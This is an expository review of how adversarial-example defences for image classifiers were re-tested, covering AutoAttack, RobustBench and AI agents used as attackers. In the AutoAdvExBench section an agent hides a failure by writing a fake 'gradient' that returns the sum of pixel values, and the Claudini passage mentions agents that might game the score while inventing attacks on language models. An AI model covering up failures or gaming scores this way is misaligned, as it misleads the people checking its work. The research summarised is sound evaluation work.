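*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine such defences on CIFAR-10. It also tested the static model, the same network without the test-time optimisation. The perturbation budget was 8/255, except for closed-loop control, where it was 2/255.

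| Defence | Reported | Re-measured | Static model | Running time compared with static model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE (Kang and others) | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2 times |
| Closed-loop control (Chen and others) | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59 times |
| Attacking attacks (Wu and others) | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46 times |
| Anti-adversaries (Alfarra and others) | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |
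| Self-supervised purification (Shi and others) | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 times |
| Latent distribution (Qian and others) | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4 times |
| AID-purifier (Hwang and others) | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40 times |
| Natural supervision (Mao and others) | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 times |
| Score-based purification (Yoon and others) | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176 times |

The closed-loop control paper claimed an accuracy of about 50%. Croce and colleagues list its reported accuracy as 34.5%, but they measured that figure themselves by rebuilding the defence and repeating the original type of attack.

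The defence by Mao and others had a claimed accuracy of 63.83%, and the re-test measured 58.4%. The static model already had 59.4%, so the claimed figure implied that the defence raised accuracy by about four percentage points, but in the re-test it lowered accuracy by one. The gap between claimed and re-tested accuracy was much larger for the defence by Yoon and others, yet that defence still raised accuracy from 0% to 33.7%. This may be a real improvement over an undefended network, although static models with adversarial training do better with far less computation.

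None of the five defences built on an already robust static model improved it on CIFAR-10. Four appeared to make it worse, but mostly by one or two percentage points. Croce and colleagues ran most of these tests on 1,000 pictures, so a difference that small is only ten or twenty pictures. The results are better evidence that the defences did not help than that they did harm.

Several of the original evaluations tested the full defence on adversarial examples made for the static model. They often used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks by Croce and Hein, which by default returns the unaltered picture when it cannot fool the model. Since the static models were already robust, most of the pictures in these tests were not adversarial. Croce and colleagues instead kept the strongest altered version of each picture, even if it had not fooled the static model. For the neural ODE defence, this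 reduced accuracy from 60.9% to 52.2%, slightly below the static model's 53.9%.

The anti-adversary defence changes each picture to make the network more confident in its current prediction. This almost never changes the label, so the defence could not have worked, and any measured improvement must come from making the attack harder to run. Under an attack that used only the predicted labels, accuracy was 66.6% with or without the defence. Adversarial examples made on the static model reduced both figures to 63.7%.

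Yoon and others had used BPDA to skip their defence's cleaning process on the backward pass, although the process had usable gradients. Croce and colleagues used those gradients and averaged over the randomness, which is why measured robustness fell from 69.71% to 33.7%. Chen and others had argued that an adaptive attack on their defence was not feasible, but BPDA broke it.

Croce and colleagues could not reproduce every defence exactly. They had to write their own code for the defence by Wu and others. For the one by Mao and others, they processed 50 images at a time instead of 512, which may have weakened the defence. Both versions still gave results similar to the original ones under the published type of attack.

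### Responses from the defence authors

Tramèr and colleagues contacted the groups behind all thirteen defences before publishing and offered to share their adversarial examples or code. Twelve groups replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked, and one did not reply. All the groups had published their own code or provided it on request, so Tramèr and colleagues rarely had to rebuild a defence themselves, which is what Carlini had done when he made his mistake with SAP.

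The code for *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* used a version of PGD that left out the sign function, so the size of each step depended on the size of the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues had taken this for an error until the authors replied that it was intentional. They still thought the defence would probably have been stronger with standard PGD, because it relies on counting the attack's steps.

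Tramèr and colleagues wrote that some versions of the ideas behind these defences might well improve robustness, but that only a strong adaptive evaluation could establish this. When they attacked ME-Net's network without the step that deletes and rebuilds pixels, they could not reduce its accuracy below 10%, whereas an ordinary network would have fallen to about zero. Training on damaged and rebuilt pictures seems to have made the network slightly more robust, as its designers had expected.

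Croce and colleagues likewise wrote that their results did not refute test-time adaptation as a whole. They suggested that the extra computation could even become an advantage if it added more to the attacker's workload than to the defender's.

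## Later re-tests of single defences: coding errors, randomness and repeated repairs

In the re-tests of 2020 and 2022, most inflated figures came from attacks that the original authors had designed or tuned badly. In several later cases, the figures were inflated because a coding mistake kept the attack from working or because the testers judged a randomised defence on a single run.

### SABRE

Diallo and Patras presented SABRE in 2024 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer-security conference. SABRE filters noise out of each input before an adversarially trained network classifies it. They reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11% at a budget of 8/255.

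Carlini (2024) pointed out in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that some of SABRE's other figures were impossible. Its accuracy on MNIST was over 60% at an L∞ budget of 0.5, although an attacker with that budget can turn every digit into a grey square, which limits accuracy to 10%. On a set of speech recordings, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.40% under seven steps of PGD.

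Diallo and Patras replied that SABRE filters noisy inputs more strongly, so an attack could well improve accuracy. But an attacker can leave the input unchanged, and Carlini observed that doing so would have been a stronger attack than those in the paper. Diallo and Patras accepted the theoretical limit at a budget of 0.5 but wrote that a given attack might not find the necessary changes. However, producing the grey square requires no search, so an attack that misses it provides little evidence about the defence.

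The high figures came from an error in the evaluation code. SABRE's filter has usable gradients, but the code wrapped it in BPDA, which is meant for operations without them. The attack therefore used 1 as the filter's derivative instead of its real gradient. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, removed the wrapper by changing one line. The original attack then reduced accuracy on MNIST to under 5% at a budget of 0.3, and to 0% when run for 100 steps instead of seven. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell to 0%.

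Diallo and Patras acknowledged the result and changed the defence three times. Each new version looked robust until Carlini made another small change to the attack.

| Version | Why the attack failed | Carlini's change | CIFAR-10 accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | BPDA replaced a useful gradient | Remove BPDA | 0% |
| First repair | The gradient of a rounding step pointed backwards | Add BPDA around the rounding | 0% |
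| Second repair | Rounding made the gradient zero | Switch off the rounding during the search | 0% |
| Third repair | PGD moved the wrong way, for unknown reasons | Reverse the direction of each step | 4% |

The first repair rounded every pixel value before the filter, a step that the paper had not mentioned. Ordinary rounding has no useful gradient, so the code used a rounding function of its own. For a value u, already scaled so that the function rounds to whole numbers, the code works out as

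$$r(u) = \lfloor u \rfloor + s(u) - e\,u$$

Here s(u) is 1 if u should round up and 0 if it should round down, and e is a small constant. True rounding never decreases as u increases, but between its jumps this function has a slope of −e. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient, so even a tiny negative slope moves every pixel in the wrong direction.

Carlini measured the 0% for the first repair on a CIFAR-10 network that he trained himself with the published code. On MNIST, where the repair rounded each pixel to 0 or 1, his attack succeeded only 21% of the time. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.3 rarely affects the rounded value. Earlier researchers had measured 13% for this kind of rounding alone, which suggests that the rest of SABRE added nothing.

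For the second repair, Diallo and Patras supplied their own trained network, which appeared to keep about 90% accuracy under PGD. This version rounded to eight levels with no attempt to preserve a gradient, so PGD had none to follow. Carlini searched for adversarial examples with the rounding turned off, then tested them with it turned on.

The third repair removed the rounding. Diallo and Patras said that this version matched their original experiments, although they had earlier said that rounding was necessary and that they had left it out of the first release by mistake. When Carlini ran the supplied PGD test, accuracy rose to 100%, while the paper had reported 93%. An attack that raises accuracy must be going the wrong way, so he reversed the direction of the steps. He sent the resulting adversarial examples to Diallo and Patras, but they did not check them.

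The two sides also disagreed about what counts as an adaptive attack. Diallo and Patras used the term to mean choosing the most successful of several existing attacks for each input, and left attacks designed against SABRE for future work. They had tested SABRE against a static set of attacks, but their paper described it as almost as robust to adaptive attacks as to weak ones.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

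In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried to imitate the many small eye movements through which people see an object. Their network receives each picture as a stack of four copies at different resolutions, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. They had also noticed that an attack on a network's final layer leaves the predictions of most earlier layers nearly intact, so they trained a small classifier on each layer and combined the results.

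The combining rule, CrossMax, uses the scores that every layer gives every class. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. It then subtracts each class's highest resulting score across the layers from all of that class's scores. Each class's final score is its third-highest result, so an attack cannot succeed by completely fooling just one layer.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan used no adversarial training and reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, at an L∞ budget of 8/255. They tested the network with a version of AutoAttack meant for random defences, on 128 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 512 for CIFAR-100. With 128 pictures, the sampling error on the 72% is about four percentage points. They also noted that attacks on the network produced changes people could recognise as features of the wrong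 class, and took this as a sign of robustness.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, could not test the strongest models because these were not public. They trained the defence with the published code and measured 61.8% and 47.9% with AutoAttack. Those figures are the right starting point for their own attack, which they improved in stages on 100 pictures:

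| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Search with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average over the randomness (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The gradient masking came from the defence's randomness and from CrossMax. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around a picture, the randomness produced large spikes, which became much smaller after averaging. Adversarial examples found without CrossMax still fooled the full defence, so CrossMax had hindered the attacker's search more than it had protected the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had wanted the third-highest score to come from different layers as an attacker tried to change it. This switching probably also makes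 the gradient a poor guide for the attack, because each gradient reflects only the scores that count at that moment.

Some robustness seems to remain on CIFAR-100, where random guessing would give 1%. The CIFAR-10 figure is weaker evidence of robustness, since a classifier that gave every picture the same label would score 10%.

The original version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) reported only 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, figures that Zhang and colleagues had to correct. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traced them to a bug. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds and limited the change in each one to 8/255, but measured it from the previous round's output instead of from the original picture. The total change was about 31/255 by the fourth round and could reach 160/255.

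The re-testers accepted the correction and thanked Fort for finding the bug. Their revised attack saves its pictures to disk, and a separate program then checks them against the original pictures and the original defence.

Fort measured over 20% on CIFAR-100 with properly limited attacks, a figure he called preliminary. This does not contradict the 13.6%, because he used a stronger model that draws on all 54 layers. He also argued that some successful attacks should not count as errors because they change what people see. At a lecture, he showed an altered picture of a house that the network had labelled a road, and most of the audience chose "road" too. But he reported this for only two pictures, and the audience chose from a short list of labels. Zhang and colleagues found recognisable changes in some of their adversarial examples and none in others.

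### Diffusion-based purification

A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to turn random noise into pictures by removing the noise in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to clean pictures before an ordinary classifier labels them. Their method, DiffPure, first mixes the altered picture x_a with random noise ε:

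$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. The number α sets how much of the picture survives the mixing. Too little noise leaves the attacker's change in place, and too much may cause the model to rebuild a picture of something else.

Nie and colleagues reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 up to 5.44 percentage points higher than the best adversarially trained networks. They reported accuracies of 70.64% and 71.29% for two networks at a budget of 8/255.

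#### Faulty gradients

An adaptive attack on DiffPure needs the gradient of the whole cleaning process, and the usual way of computing it keeps every step in memory. To save memory, Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. They expected the result to be close to the true gradient if numerical errors stayed small, but later researchers found it too inaccurate for a strong attack. *DiffAttack* (2023) lowered the two figures to 46.88% and 45.31%.

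BPDA does not solve the problem either, because it gives a poor gradient for diffusion purifiers. It treats the purifier's derivative as 1. This works well for filters that return nearly the same picture, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that diffusion purifiers make large changes even to unaltered pictures.

Checkpointing makes exact gradients possible by saving the picture after each step and repeating the rest of the calculation when the attack needs it. But *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, NeurIPS 2025) reports faults in earlier versions of this too. A common software library rounds the times at which the diffusion model runs, and attack code that does not allow for this computes the gradient at slightly different times from those the defence used. Other tests averaged over too few random runs to get a steady gradient.

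The most extreme case was MimicDiffusion, a related defence with a reported accuracy of 92.67%. It starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the cleaning. The gradient through this guidance requires second derivatives, which the software leaves out by default, so the original attack had no meaningful gradient to use. With the second derivatives included, Kassis and colleagues measured an accuracy of 25.78% under a majority vote over 128 runs.

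#### Scoring a random defence

DiffPure draws new noise each time it cleans a picture, so it may classify the same adversarial example correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Most earlier tests ran the defence only once on each finished example. If the defence mislabels a picture on 30% of runs, a single run will count that picture as robust 70% of the time, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If the system instead cleans the picture ten times and takes a majority vote, the attack will usually fail.

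Kassis and colleagues applied both these stricter scores to 256 CIFAR-10 images. They also tested GDMP, a similar defence that uses the input to guide the cleaning.

| Defence | Gradient | Correct on all ten runs | Correct by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| DiffPure | Exact | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| GDMP | Exact | 7.03% | 16.8% |

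The original figure for DiffPure with this network was 71.29%. Under majority voting, the better gradient alone accounts for a fall of 33 percentage points. The first column applies when a system cleans each picture once and lets people try again. Majority voting differs from the defence Nie and colleagues proposed and needs more computation, so 39.45% is a generous figure for theirs.

A separate re-test by Du, Hill and Cai (2026), *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, gave a similar result. It used exact gradients and combined 50 runs for each of 510 pictures. The network with a reported accuracy of 70.64% scored 42.75%. Purification therefore gives an ordinary classifier substantial robustness, but far less than Nie and colleagues claimed.

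Du and colleagues also found that careless scoring can favour the attacker. If a tester stops at the first run on which the defence fails, some recorded successes will be due to luck. When they rescored adversarial examples from DiffAttack with 50 runs, accuracy was 61.57%, compared with the 46.88% originally reported.

Kassis and colleagues later reduced DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy to about 3% with an attack that makes smooth changes across broad areas of the image. The attack limits these changes by a perceptual measure and does not stay within the L∞ budget, so the result is not comparable with the original claim.

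Thorough tests still take a lot of computation. In *Keep It Real* (2025), one successful attack on a diffusion purifier took two days on two A100 processors. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which proposes a newer purifier, acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of such defences and that PGD with EOT is more effective. It still uses AutoAttack, with full gradients, to allow comparison with adversarial training.

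### Defences that watch for suspicious queries

A black-box attacker often sends a model hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions of one picture and learns from the answers. Stateful defences record past queries and look for such a series. OARS, an adaptive attack that adjusts its queries to avoid detection, had defeated earlier stateful defences, but three recent ones, GWAD, QPA and AdvQDet, reportedly reduced its success rate to 0%.

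GWAD analyses how each query differs from the one before, and QPA groups similar queries into graphs and searches for unusual ones. AdvQDet compares each new picture with the stored ones using an image model trained to recognise altered copies. *AdvQDet* (2024) reported that the defence detected 97% of attacks within three queries and 99% within five.

In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2026), Ali, Azad and colleagues confirmed the reported 0% success rate of OARS against AdvQDet. AdvQDet detected OARS from about the fourth query onwards, so the attack had no chance to adapt. They then tried other attacks, some quite ordinary.

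| Defence | L∞ budget | Separate runs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWAD | 0.01 | 1 | 63.8% |
| QPA | 0.05 | 1 | 59.5% |
| QPA | 0.05 | 5 | 67.5% |
| AdvQDet | 0.05 | 1 | 21.0% |
| AdvQDet | 0.05 | 10 | 39.0% |
| AdvQDet | Up to 0.09 | 22 | 75.5% |

The figures for GWAD and QPA come from Square Attack, an existing method that changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. The original evaluations mostly measured changes by L2 distance. Square Attack's L2 version succeeded against QPA only 1% of the time, but its L∞ version succeeded far more often. Almost all of the images that succeeded against GWAD also met the original L2 limit, so that result does not depend on a new threat model.

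AdvQDet required a new attack, DazzlePatch. The attacker cuts out the middle of the target picture, about half its area, and places it inside a different photograph for every query. This makes the queries look less alike while the attacker gradually alters the middle. Once the model gives a wrong answer, the attacker keeps raising the model's confidence in that answer, so that the error is more likely to remain when the attacker restores the original border at the end.

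The original claim for AdvQDet was for a budget of 0.05, so the 75.5% figure does not re-test it. The figures for repeated runs also assume that the defence has deleted its records of earlier runs. This is plausible for QPA, which clears its records every 24 hours, but AdvQDet had no settled schedule for deleting old records. The single run at 0.05 avoids both problems, and its 21% success rate is enough to refute a general claim of complete robustness. A few of these successes may not be failures of the detector. In an ordinary Square Attack, the classifier mislabelled 4.5% of the pictures on the first query, before there was a series of queries to detect.

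Other detectors' results have also depended on the attack. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) tested Blacklight, an earlier stateful defence, which detected between 95% and 100% of older attacks but never detected the paper's new attack.

A defence can also achieve a high detection rate by flagging too many harmless queries. The AdvQDet paper did not report false alarms, so Ali and colleagues measured them on German traffic signs. With a similarity threshold of 0.90, AdvQDet flagged 90.69% of the signs for a 30 km/h limit as attacks because they resembled signs of other classes. Raising the threshold to 0.95 reduced this to 31.84%. AdvQDet answers a flagged query with the stored label of the most similar earlier picture, so a false alarm can give an honest user the wrong sign. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels'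 Temporality* (2026) suggests that Blacklight might similarly flag successive stills from a security camera.

### How far single cases generalise

A case report can prove that a particular defence fails and show how the original test missed the failure. Others can check the proof by measuring the altered pictures and running the defence on them, which is how Fort's correction could settle the dispute over the budget.

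These reports cannot show how common such faults are, because the defences were chosen for their reported results. Carlini examined SABRE after seeing impossible figures, and Ali and colleagues picked their three defences because of the claims of 0%. Carlini wrote in 2024 that he had broken over 30 published defences, but calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many comparable defences he or others had tested and failed to break.

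## Automated re-testing: fixed attack suites, leaderboards and AI agents

Most of the re-tests described so far required an expert to study each defence and design an attack for it. Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run on a new defence without making any choices. They found that even papers trying to follow the 2019 guidelines of Carlini and colleagues could report inflated robustness figures, and they blamed the need to tune attacks for each defence. In 2020 they published AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks with fixed settings.

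### How AutoAttack works

Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. With ordinary PGD, the tester chooses one step size for the whole run, and a poor choice can make a model look robust. Auto-PGD starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at fixed points, which in a 100-step run come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size and returns to the best picture found so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. The search therefore starts wide and becomes more local.

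The first version maximises the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can shrink to zero when the logits are very large. The second uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to avoid this, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{z_w - z_y}{z_{\text{1st}} - z_{\text{3rd}}}$$

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class and z_w is the highest logit among the wrong classes. The denominator is the highest of all the logits minus the third-highest. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the next two have 3 and 1, the loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Logits of 500, 300 and 100 give the same result, so scaling up the logits, as defensive distillation did, doesn't change the loss. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR against nine wrong classes in turn, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10.

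The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that makes the model give a wrong label, again with nine targets. The fourth, Square Attack, is the random search that later defeated two of the query-monitoring defences. It uses no gradients, and AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per picture.

The attacks run one after another, and each tries only the pictures on which the earlier ones failed. A picture counts as robust only if all four fail. The tester supplies the model, the pictures and the budget. Croce and Hein fixed all other settings across models and data sets, so a tester cannot weaken the attacks by choosing bad ones.

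### Results for more than 50 models

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on models from 35 papers, most of them from leading conferences. Of the 49 models without randomness, 48 had lower robust accuracy than their papers had reported. The median gap was about four percentage points, but it was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The largest gap was for an MNIST model whose robust accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to 0%.

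AutoAttack also found lower robust accuracy than reported in all nine tests of randomised models, by more than 10 percentage points in seven of them. For these tests, Croce and Hein averaged the gradient over 20 random draws at each step. They left out the FAB attack because it produces images that the model only just misclassifies, so a little randomness can make the model classify them correctly again.

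The four attacks differed greatly in how reliable they were on the 49 models:

| Attack | Models on which it alone beat the paper's own test | Largest shortfall compared with the best of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 21 | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 45 | Under 12 points |
| FAB | 39 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 17 | 70 points |

The 89-point shortfall comes from a CIFAR-10 model by Pang and colleagues. The cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD left the model's accuracy at 89.48%, but the DLR version reduced it to 0%. Square Attack was the weakest of the four by the first measure, but it beat the published test on all nine MNIST models.

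The sample has some gaps because several authors did not reply to Croce and Hein or could not provide a model or code. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence and did not present it as the strongest possible attack.

### How RobustBench admits and flags models

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. An earlier website, RobustML, relied entirely on outside researchers to submit re-tests, and too few did. The RobustBench maintainers instead run AutoAttack on each model themselves and supplement this with outside results.

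RobustBench accepts only models that have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and classify an image without running an optimisation on it. Croce and colleagues argued that defences outside these rules often just make gradient-based attacks harder, and that no standard attack worked reliably on them. The rules exclude thermometer encoding, randomised purifiers such as DiffPure, and most defences that adapt at test time. RobustBench therefore covers the defences that are easiest to test, and its figures are probably more accurate than those in the field as a whole.

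Each entry must have a public paper, and its authors must give the maintainers the trained model, though they don't have to publish it. A team can temporarily list its own AutoAttack result without handing over the model, but the maintainers mark such entries as unverified and may remove them later.

The leaderboard shows AutoAttack's figure next to the "best known" accuracy, the lowest found in any test. It also shows a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Such a drop is a known sign of masked gradients.

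Croce and colleagues introduced this warning because of a network that used the k-Winners-Take-All function and had a reported accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 18.50%, and Square Attack accounted for more than ten points of the drop. Restarting Square Attack 30 times reduced accuracy to 7.40%.

### Adversarial training since 2018

In RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table of April 2026, the network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 44.04% under the best known attack, the same as AutoAttack had measured in 2020. The original paper had reported 45.8%, so years of stronger attacks lowered the figure by less than two points. Croce and colleagues noted that the two best attacks on this network differed by only 0.03 points. Researchers have tested so many new attacks on it that they would probably have found a much better one if it existed, though this is not a proof.

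Later teams kept the basic method but used more training data, larger networks and refinements such as averaging the weights over the course of training. The table compares five of these networks on CIFAR-10, all at a budget of 8/255 or just below.

| Network | Authors' figure | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and others, 2018 | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| TRADES (Zhang and others), 2019 | 56.43% | 53.08% |
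| Carmon and others, 2019 | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Gowal and others, 2020 | 65.87% | 65.88% |
| Rebuffi and others, 2021 | 66.56% | 66.58% |

Croce and Hein list 47.04% for the first network, slightly above the 45.8% in the original paper. The first three figures were about three points too high. For the last two networks, the authors had run AutoAttack together with another attack, and there was no gap. At least for ordinary adversarial training, a team that uses a strong standard test can get an accurate figure for its own work.

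The best CIFAR-10 entry on the leaderboard in April 2026 was a 2024 network by Bartoldson and others, trained with 300 million synthetic images. It had 93.68% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 73.71% robust accuracy. An attacker can therefore still make it misclassify about a fifth of the test pictures it would otherwise get right.

On ImageNet, the perturbation budget is only 4/255. The highest robust accuracy among the models that Croce and colleagues distribute with the RobustBench software is 59.68%, about twice the 29.22% of an adversarially trained network from 2019. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a result 11.4 points above the previous record, also under AutoAttack, but the collection does not include that model.

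Robust models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary models on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares the two and reports that the newest robust models lose less accuracy than the early ones did, but the loss remains substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

#### Adversarially trained models that mask gradients

Some variants of adversarial training failed badly. Croce and Hein tested three that had appeared to be far more robust than the network of Mądry and colleagues:

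| Variant | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.40% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 57.23% | 56.64% | 61.30% | 34.22% |

All three were less robust than the older network. The cross-entropy attack gave figures close to the published ones, which suggests that the original tests had failed in the same way. Square Attack also did better than the cross-entropy attack on the first two variants, which again points to masked gradients.

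Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, a review of robustness testing, reports that Li and colleagues found that TRADES, an established method, masks gradients with some choices of batch size, learning rate and the weight given to robustness. The TRADES network in the earlier table shows no sign of this. The DLR attack alone left it with 53.10% accuracy, and adding the other three attacks lowered that by only 0.02 points.

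Talluri also describes work by Guo and colleagues on "imbalanced gradients", where one part of the attack's loss dominates the gradient and sends the attack in a poor direction. An attack designed to correct this reportedly beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 models. This is good evidence that AutoAttack misses some adversarial examples, but the margin can be tiny. The attacks that beat AutoAttack on the Gowal and Rebuffi networks did so by 0.01 and 0.02 points.

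### What a fixed suite can miss

AutoAttack's figures are upper bounds on robustness, as any attack's are, and RobustBench lists several that later attacks lowered. In four cases, researchers had added a component to an adversarially trained network. Three of the additions are versions of MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal values. The fourth is a larger version of the neural ODE defence from the 2022 re-test. The CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench's separate table for that data set.

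| Addition | Network without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under an adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, second network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each addition seemed to make the network more robust under AutoAttack and slightly less robust under the adapted attack. The adaptations were simple. For MeanSparse, testers combined Auto-PGD with BPDA, a technique from 2018. For the neural ODE network, they added adversarial examples made on the original network. RobustBench's automatic warning flags the neural ODE network but none of the MeanSparse networks, so a model can mask gradients without triggering it.

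These errors are small because the underlying networks were already robust. Errors can be much larger for defences that RobustBench would not accept, such as the randomised "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence, where the error was roughly 50 points.

Researchers can also tune a defence to a fixed test, even without meaning to. If a team tries fifty versions of an idea and publishes the one with the highest AutoAttack score, it selects partly for robustness and partly for whatever makes AutoAttack's four attacks fail. Croce and colleagues expected this problem, so they ask other researchers to submit adaptive attacks.

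A different mix of attacks would help only to some extent. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses a program to assemble the suite instead of picking attacks by hand, but the program chooses from the same attacks as AutoAttack, so a defence that defeats all of them would pass either test.

A leaderboard position also applies to only one threat model. In an example that Croce and colleagues provide with their software, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog added, while three networks robust to L∞ changes correctly classified between 22.0% and 38.8%.

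### AI agents as attackers

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their thirteen re-tests that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken every defence and each attack needed careful tuning. The RobustBench maintainers similarly write that adaptive evaluations "cannot be standardized by definition".

This is a good argument against relying on a fixed list of attacks, because someone can always build a defence that the list fails to break. It is a weaker argument against using a program that can read a defence's code, work out why an attack is failing and write a better attack. In 2020 only a person could do this, but AI agents (language models that can run programs and act on the results) may now be able to.

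#### AutoAdvExBench

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 75 defences to break. Of these, 51 were real research code and 24 came from a self-study course on attacking defences. The course reimplements published defences in code that is as simple as possible to analyse.

To find the research code, Carlini and colleagues narrowed 612,495 papers down to 211 that proposed sufficiently different defences and had public code. They could get the defences from only 46 of these papers to run, mostly because the code depended on outdated software or lacked instructions. Anyone re-testing old defences, by hand or with an agent, will run into the same difficulty.

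For each defence, the agent could use the paper, the code, a working version of the model and 1,000 images. It had to return altered versions of the images within an L∞ limit (8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 0.3 for MNIST). The attack counted as a success if accuracy fell below half its normal level. A program can check this, so the result does not depend on anyone's opinion.

| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Research code broken |
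|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The agents scored much lower on research code because they often failed before they could attack. Carlini and colleagues divided the work into four successive steps: running the model on an image, obtaining usable gradients, carrying out a single FGSM step, and extending this to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first step for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11.

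Many defences process pictures with code that is hard to rewrite in a form that has gradients. In one case the agent hid this difficulty by writing a "gradient" that returned the sum of the pixel values. When a defence had obfuscated gradients, PGD ran but made no progress, and the agent never found the right repair. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, an old machine-learning library. The models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

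The agents therefore failed partly because of poor software engineering. But the early agents' difficulty repairing attacks that made no progress did support the argument by Tramèr and colleagues that this skill could not be automated. Giving the agents a published paper describing a successful attack on the defence did not help much.

The scoring also affects what the percentages mean. Under the best known attacks, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network falls from 87.14% to 44.04%, which is still slightly more than half of the original. An agent could match those attacks on such a network and get no credit, so a perfect attacker might score less than 100%. Carlini and colleagues also warn that a successful attack does not definitively break the defence, because they may have used a simplified version of it or poor settings.

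The 37% figure is for 2025 agents, and newer ones can probably do better. A single agent's success rate on research code more than doubled between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. The early attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so authors could easily run an agent on their own defence before publishing it.

#### Claudini

*Claudini* (2026) had agents invent better algorithms for attacking language models, rather than attack one defence after another. The agents started with more than 30 existing methods and their results, then repeatedly proposed a new method, tested it and used the result to plan the next. People could step in if an agent got stuck or tried to game the score.

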